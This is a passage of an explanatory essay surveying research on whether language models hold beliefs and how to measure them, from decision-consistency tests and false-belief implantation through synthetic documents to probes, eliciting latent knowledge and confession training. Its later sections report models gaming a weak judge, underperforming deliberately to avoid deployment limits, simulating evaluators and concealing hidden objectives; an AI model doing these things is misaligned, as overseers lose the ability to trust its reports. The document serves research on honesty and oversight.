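The computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues in a blog post that it wouldn't be useful to describe an agent as having beliefs if its response to one situation revealed nothing about its response to any other. Like the interpretationists, Wilder adds that the agent's behaviour has to follow from its beliefs roughly as a reasonable agent's would, since otherwise strange enough beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour. Wilder has helped turn this idea into a measurement.

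### Sixteen questions about one patient

For *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Wilder gave nine models the profiles of 500 patients, with details such as age, weight and smoking, and asked 16 separate questions about each patient. Every question depended on whether they had chronic kidney disease, which the profile didn't reveal.

Three questions asked how likely the disease was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 set a standard for saying yes, at four different levels and in three different ways. At the 20% level, they went like this:

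- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Would you accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise?
- Would you screen the patient if missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy person?

Someone who is 20% sure of the disease should be indifferent to the bet, because the expected gain (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points). The same holds for the costs, so an agent that wants the best average result should start saying yes to all three questions at the same degree of belief.

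Smolin and Wilder assume that for each patient a model has one hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. They relate it to decisions through log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, negative below that and positive above it. For each decision,

log-odds of saying yes = a + b × (log-odds of z)

The number b, which must be positive, measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Yes and no are equally likely when the log-odds of z equal −a/b. For a question at the 20% level, −a/b should equal the log-odds of 0.2, or about −1.39. The table shows two imaginary models that both switch at 20%, one with b = 0.5 and the other with b = 4.

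| Degree of belief | Chance of yes, b = 0.5 | Chance of yes, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

Knowing a model's degree of belief would let someone predict nearly all of the second model's decisions, but would help only a little with the first's.

The researchers estimated a and b for each question from some of the patients. For new patients, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, estimating z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They repeated this with 500 positions from Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and with 500 forecasts of which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average.

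For the strongest models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, meaning they put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. They also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, whose decisions depended only weakly on the estimated belief. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

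In a harder test, the researchers estimated the formula from two ways of setting the standard, such as probabilities and costs, and then predicted the bets. In another, they estimated it from two subjects and applied it to the third. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate in both tests, and even when the researchers combined the two. Knowing about kidney patients doesn't help anyone find werewolves, so the formula must have captured something about how these models get from a likelihood to a decision.

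Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent question about costs. A single belief could still be behind both answers, since a person who dislikes gambling would do the same. This difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best of them, the probability the model stated when asked was over 90% as useful for predicting its other answers as everything else it had said about the case, so simply asking these models works well on questions like these.

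Small models often fail at much simpler decisions. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked models with up to 12 billion parameters for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then asked for a decision about the same student, with costs attached. The models often changed their estimate when costs were introduced, although the costs had no bearing on the probability, and made choices that didn't follow from the estimate they had just given. Training them to keep their first estimate and act on it made them much more consistent, often even on subjects they hadn't been trained on. The training added no new information about the students, so at least part of the problem had been how the models used their estimates.

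### Consistent answers without belief

Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital's risk formula can turn a patient's age and blood pressure into a score, and simple rules can turn the score into consistent decisions, but few people would say that the formula believes the patient is ill. A language model can do the same for subjects as different as kidneys and werewolves, but the sceptic can answer that this makes it a more general formula.

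The prompts also told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, so a model might estimate the probability anew in that reasoning each time and then apply the rule in the question. Its 16 answers would agree because it calculates reliably, even if it had no standing belief about the patient before the first question. A dispositionalist could be content with that. A representationalist would want to know whether the same internal state lies behind all 16 answers, and behaviour can't show that.

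Another test of a stated belief is whether it leaves anything out. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them, and over many such pairs the patient it diagnoses is usually the one who is ill. Its decisions, like Marta's budget, would then contain information missing from its stated probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four diagnostic tasks and found such information in all 16 combinations, though mostly in small amounts. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% to 6% for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout.

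A model could pass this test perfectly without believing what it reported. Passing means only that the model behaves like some roughly rational agent with those beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass, presumably by choosing actions that match its reports.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

In these experiments, nobody knew beforehand what the models believed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Believe It or Not* by trying to give a model a false belief they had chosen, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

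For each of 24 false claims, the researchers began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. Another model used it to generate roughly 40,000 documents, including textbooks, news articles and academic papers, that all treated the claim as true. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without the web pages the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For comparison, they also tried putting each claim in a persuasive prompt, and editing the network directly, as in the experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

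To find out how deeply the model had absorbed a claim, the researchers first checked whether it used the claim without a reminder. They asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Then they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the mistake in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they applied truth probes to its activations.

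Direct editing mostly failed. The persuasive prompts got the model to use the claims in its work, but it often gave them up under pressure. Training on documents worked best, and how well it worked depended mainly on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of claim | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Could a specially trained probe pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
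| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly | In two cases out of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The trained models sometimes argued back to persuade their opponent. Thinking for longer didn't correct them either. The reasoning of a different model, Qwen3-32B, included the fact that 350°F was the common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. The gravity model was less consistent. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Schwitzgebel would presumably say that this model was in between believing and not believing, like Henrik.

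These results are hard to explain as repetition, because although some of the documents may have mentioned bakery budgets, the programming tasks looked nothing like them. One result does count against calling these states beliefs. Revising the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made little difference to how well the models absorbed the claims. People are supposed to give more weight to better sources, and Friedman and Duede treat responding to evidence as part of what separates belief from acceptance. But the models resisted implausible claims, so they did respond to evidence to some extent.

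The implanted claims provide something like a false-belief test for probes. A truth probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false. Its output therefore matched what the model had learned rather than the facts, much as the brain classifiers' output matched what people thought they remembered. But the probe gave the same results when the claim came only from a prompt, even though the prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged. So a reading of "true" doesn't show how firmly a model holds a claim.

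The last column of the table comes from a stricter test on a smaller model. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and trained a probe specifically to separate true from false. Even where the probe succeeded, that doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the false claims. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting traces of this difference.

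### One network or many conversations?

Training on documents changes the network, so the claim about cakes turns up in every conversation, whereas a prompt affects only the conversation it is in. When someone says that "the model" believes something, they could mean the network or the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey these and other candidates in *Where is the Mind?*.

A model's beliefs are hard to attribute to the trained network itself, because its behavior varies so much between conversations that no coherent set of beliefs would predict it. The network also doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't learn that a user's name is Ines. The beliefs are hard to attribute to the hardware too, because a company may process the first message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while each machine handles many other conversations at once.

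That leaves the network as it runs in one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. If a user mentions a nut allergy and the model later leaves the walnuts out of a recipe, we can naturally say that this instance believed the user had an allergy. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, which is the series of instances that carry on the conversation in turn.

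The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation the way a mind would have to. In his view, only the transcript and the same network reading it connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than words from earlier tokens to later ones. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 100 earlier positions in each of 80 layers through 8 sets of stored values, which makes 64,000 links of 128 numbers each. They therefore favour the instance over the thread, since a new model that takes over has only the text. But the network computed all those numbers from the text, so Birch could answer that they add no information to what the transcript and the network already contain.

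Smolin and Wilder tested how much the conversation affects a model's answers. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case, such as how likely a certain player was to be a werewolf, without asking for a number. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each case, then continued each one five times with a request for a probability, which gave 25 answers per case.

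About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning they followed. If the answers depended only on the network, those that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than those that followed different reasoning. The rest of the variation may have arisen later, since the models could reason further before giving a number. In a related test, the researchers used a model's answers in one branch to predict its decisions in another. These predictions were fairly accurate, but predictions within the same branch were better, sometimes by a lot.

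Conversations with the same network have similar starting points but can develop differently. If a model says in one conversation that there is a 60% chance Jamie is the werewolf, that is a reasonable readout of the conclusion reached in that conversation. Finding out which conclusions the network tends to produce would take many conversations and a look at the spread of answers.

### When a model plays Darwin

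A single network can also play different characters, even within one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two more candidates: a character as it appears in one conversation, and a character across all the conversations in which the network plays it. They take these seriously partly because researchers have found directions in activations that correspond to character traits.

If a model playing Charles Darwin says that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, it might be acting, or it might have adopted Darwin's beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared several ways of turning a model into a historical figure. They used ten real people and five typical figures from the past, and for each one they collected false statements that the person would have accepted and others on the same topics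 that the person would have rejected.

They rescaled a truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also presented a claim as something the model had already said, asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model still affirmed the claim. In a third test, they checked whether the model relied on the claim when answering a further question. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

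| Training | Change in probe score | Stood by the claim | Relied on it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| "Character training" towards a written description of the person's values and outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The third kind of training uses one narrow type of bad behaviour rather than historical figures. Researchers had found that this can make a model malicious in general, which they call emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a model trained this way on other falsehoods, and the change of 0.28 is for statements that denied or praised historical atrocities.

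The model trained on 300 answers seems to have been acting. It almost always identified itself as the historical figure when asked who it was, but its probe scores barely changed and it usually backed down when challenged. It often stayed in character as it did so, for example withdrawing a claim while still speaking as Darwin. Prompting also had little effect on the probe scores. Character training is harder to judge. It made the model much more likely to stand by the figure's false beliefs, but the model rarely stood by false statements the figure would have rejected, and its probe scores changed only slightly. The model may have partly adopted the beliefs, or it may have learned to play the figure as someone who doesn't give in easily.

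The finding about prompts seems to conflict with that of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts did make a probe classify false claims as true. But their prompts gave arguments for one claim, while the prompts here described a person and a period. A model may treat an argument as information and a description as a role to play. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may also respond to how likely a statement is to appear in a text.

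### Measuring against the default assistant

Developers train chatbots to behave by default as a helpful assistant, and one could treat this character's beliefs as the ones that count. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times to establish this belief. If the model then plays a conspiracy theorist and says that the Moon landing took place in a film studio, they count this as a lie, even though the character believes it, because the falsehood may mislead a user whatever the model was doing.

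They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the assistant and half from 15 characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They then tested eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception. On Llama 3.3 70B, six probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 at separating the assistant's answers from the characters', on the scale used for Ines's quiz.

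But the assistant's answers always followed one kind of prompt and the characters' answers another, so a probe could score well just by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, one probe's score dropped from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44. With this change, both probes tended to rate the character's falsehoods as more truthful than the facts.

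Further tests suggested what the probes had been detecting. In one, the model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. Seven of the eight probes gave the higher score to the answer that followed the instruction. The eighth scored the correct answer higher, but in the first test it had ranked false answers above true ones. Some probes also gave higher scores to answers that were more likely in the context, or to answers that matched the character's private beliefs.

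The researchers trained a new probe on examples that included correct answers given against instructions. It scored 0.98 with the original prompts and also when both answers followed the character's prompt. So while a model plays a flat-earther, its activations still contain enough information to tell what the assistant would say. However, the researchers had discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so the default belief was always true and a probe that detected facts would have done just as well. Testing the new probe on the model that learned to bake cakes at 450°F would help show whether it detects the default belief or the facts.

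The new probe had the most trouble with fictional characters, possibly because a wizard who says that magic exists is right about his own world, and it is unclear whether the model should represent his statement as false. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the character they are playing. A probe developed on the default assistant may therefore become less reliable when the model is playing another character.

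### What Noor thinks is in the jug

A model also has to keep track of people it isn't playing. In a story used by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story, but in the other she misses it and still thinks the jug contains oat milk.

The researchers gave the story to Mistral-7B, a small language model, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They trained some probes on the model's attention heads to predict whether the statement was true, and others to predict whether Noor believed it. Many heads contained information about whether the statement was true. Most heads contained none about what Noor believed, but in a group of heads in the middle layers, probes for her belief were right more than 80% of the time.

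The model seems to have used this information. Without steering, it answered only 33% of questions about characters' false beliefs correctly, because it tended to report the actual situation, as a three-year-old would. When Zhu and colleagues steered it along a direction that marked a statement as true for the character and false in reality, its accuracy rose to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The model may still not have represented beliefs as such. In these stories, a character who misses the change is always wrong about it, so the simple rule that Fabricius attributes to young children would also give the right answers.

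A model's activations for one sentence can contain several people's views of it, so a probe meant to read out the model's own beliefs might pick up someone else's. It might classify "the jug contains oat milk" as true when that is only what Noor thinks. Similarly, probes meant to detect whether film reviews were positive predicted Alice's opinion instead. As with Maxi, the researcher needs stories in which Noor is wrong. To distinguish the model's own view from the facts of the story, the model must also be wrong, in a different way from Noor.

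## Whether training can guarantee honest reports of belief

Developers would have less need to read a model's activations if they could train the model to say what it believes. They can reward true answers to questions they can check, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. But a model's reports would be most useful on questions nobody can check, where developers don't know which answers to reward.

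In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the research problem of how to train a system to tell people what it knows about things they can't see for themselves.

### A camera that still shows the diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out whichever sequence leads to footage that people would like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place.

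The predictor must have represented the tampering in some form, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple scenarios, where they are sure what happened, and hope it would also answer honestly in complicated ones.

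Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has registered about the diamond, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that.

| What happens | Can people tell? | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
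| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after perfect tampering | No | No | Yes |

The training examples come only from the first two rows, because people would mislabel the third. The two reporters give the same answers on those rows, so they receive the same reward. If people sometimes mislabel an example in a predictable way, the human simulator receives more reward because it reproduces their mistake.

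Psychologists avoid this problem by giving Maxi a false belief. Trainers can do something similar up to a point. One person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then label what really happened. Training on those labels would penalise a reporter that simulated the second person. But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would score perfectly in training but still miss a trick that only an AI could devise. Christiano and colleagues consider versions in which AI assistants improve people's understanding, and each time they find a better-informed human for the reporter to simulate.

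### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. Its main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which its developers also see. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so both the AI and the developers can guess at it.

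A variable is observable for someone if they have direct access to it when they decide what to say, and latent if they don't. Sunshine is latent for everyone here. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. This problem depends on whether a variable is latent for the people asking the questions. An AI may know more about such a variable than they do because it has better instruments or draws better conclusions from the same readings. Since the developers can't observe sunshine, the reward can depend only on somebody's judgement about it.

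Friedl and colleagues define honesty by comparing an answer with the AI's own model of the world. Let x be everything the AI observes, and let P be the probabilities its model assigns. When someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

P(Y = y | x) ≥ P(Y = y′ | x)

The answer is truthful if Y really is y. Suppose on a warm, dry day the AI's model gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, cloud 0.3 and fog 0.1. "Sunny" is the honest answer, even if there turns out to be fog. Under the definition, an honest answer is the AI's best guess, however confident the AI is. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, "sunny" would still count as honest, though the AI thinks it probably isn't sunny.

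Rewarding true answers seems like a good way to get honest ones, because an AI trying to earn the reward should give its best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that true answers and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine the answer. An AI is "capable" in their sense if it does well however conditions change. For example, if a wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a capable AI stops relying on it.

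### Why perfect feedback doesn't help

The theorem adds an evaluator, a person or program that rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this part with an engineer who checks code, but it carries over to the weather. Say the evaluator calls warm, dry days sunny and all others cloudy, and every training report comes from a summer in which this was correct. The argument then goes as follows:

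1. The AI could have either of two goals, to give the answer most likely to be true or to give the answer the evaluator would give.
2. The evaluator is always right during training, so both goals lead to the same answers.
3. An AI with the second goal therefore earns as much reward as possible, and nothing in its behaviour distinguishes it from an honest one.
4. If the training method might produce any AI that earns this much, it might produce that one.
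5. After training, a report arrives from a still, dry, freezing day in January. Both AIs have learned that such days are often clear. The honest one says "sunny", and the other, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, says "cloudy".

This can happen even if the evaluator is wrong in only one kind of situation outside the training data. If developers collected a million more summer reports with perfect labels, the two AIs would still agree on all of them.

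If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI that scores as well as possible is dishonest, because it gets a higher score by repeating the mistakes. Random errors needn't have this effect, since the AI can't predict them and may still score best by giving its honest guess.

Economists can make honest answers Ines's best option because she already wants money. Training, by contrast, has to shape the AI's aims, and developers want the AI to keep answering honestly when no reward depends on the answer.

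### How much the theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI if, for all the developers know, the method could produce any of the AIs that perform equally well in training. The conclusion follows quickly from this assumption, and I don't think it would surprise anyone who had read the 2021 report. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that, to promise honesty, a developer would need some reason to think that training favours honest systems over equally successful dishonest ones.

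Most of the other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it is: the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, the questions are unambiguous, and the AI never misreads its instruments. A real system might have no concept that corresponds to "sunshine", and then it would be unclear what an honest answer would be. Another assumption is that the AI has a single coherent model of the world, so we can't use the definition of honesty to decide what Henrik should say about women engineers.

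The theorem gives no estimate of how likely a dishonest result is, and training methods favour some solutions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, and experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. If reporting a belief is simpler than simulating an evaluator, ordinary training might usually produce honest reports.

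Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters. This might favour honesty, because a direct translator only has to locate concepts such as "diamond" in the predictor, whereas a human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning. But if the predictor represented the room as atoms, finding the diamond among them could be more complicated than simulating a person. They had more hope for penalising reporters that do a lot of computation, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they couldn't show that this would always favour the translator.

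Another proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator distinguishes situations that look identical on camera. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by answering partly at random.

The theorem doesn't cover training that uses more than the reporter's behaviour, such as penalties on how it computes its answers or feedback from probes. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods such as probes to provide feedback. However, the probe would have to detect the model's belief in the cases where people are mistaken, because a probe that detected what people would say would reward the evaluation simulator.

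Harris, Corra and colleagues tried to use a model's tendency to please its evaluator by telling the model how reliable the evaluator was. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied, and a label in the prompt indicated how easily the evaluator would be swayed. After training, the researchers used a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which was stricter than any label in training. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels, although three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. The new label was only a modest step beyond the training data, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than agreeing with it at the stricter end of the training range. The model could also do the sums, so it could easily work out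 what a perfect evaluator would say.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from task performance. After a model finishes a task, it writes a second output, called a confession, which lists what the task required and whether the answer complied. Another model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty, and the confession doesn't change the reward for the task. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should then be the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

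The argument depends on how easy it is to check the model's answer and its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the program that scores it. Cheating then gets more reward on average. In the confession, denying the cheating might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can instead admit to it and point to the line of code where it cheated, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, admitting gets more reward on average than lying.

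OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts whose sentences had set word counts, such as a letter alternating between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right, and the judge became worse at noticing violations. Yet the accuracy of the model's confessions, scored by the same judge, rose to nearly 100% during training. So the model was not just repeating what the judge would have concluded from the letter. But it may have learned what the judge would accept once someone had pointed out the mistake, which for word counts is the same as the truth. The argument gives no reason to expect honesty about tampering that no judge could verify even after a full explanation.

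The results were less clear where a good confession had to include a motive. In one test, the model had been told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. Its confessions on this test seemed to get worse after training. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the failed confessions, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

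These scores compare confessions with what the model did, not with what it believed it had done. A model that wrongly believed it had followed the instructions would score lower for saying so, though its report would be honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. This may be fairly common, since Barak and colleagues report that models fail to confess more often when they were confused than when they broke the rules on purpose.

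Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) separated belief from truth more directly in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. A score combining these two kinds of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0 to 0.98. By asking further questions, they recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

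The researchers repeated the training with hard questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. In one version, they trained it to call the right answer true and its own answer false, which largely removed the effect on hidden objectives. In the other, they trained it to call its own wrong answer true, and most of the effect returned. Repeating a wrong answer is only indirect evidence of belief, but the result suggests that training a model to state facts it doesn't accept can fail to make it candid.

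The model may have revealed its objective partly because it had become less likely to follow the developer's instructions. When a user's request conflicted with those instructions, the trained model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%, and keeping the objective secret was one of the developer's instructions. The objective was also written in the prompt, where the model could read it. A model that had acquired a goal during training might be unable to describe it, even if it had no tendency to conceal it.
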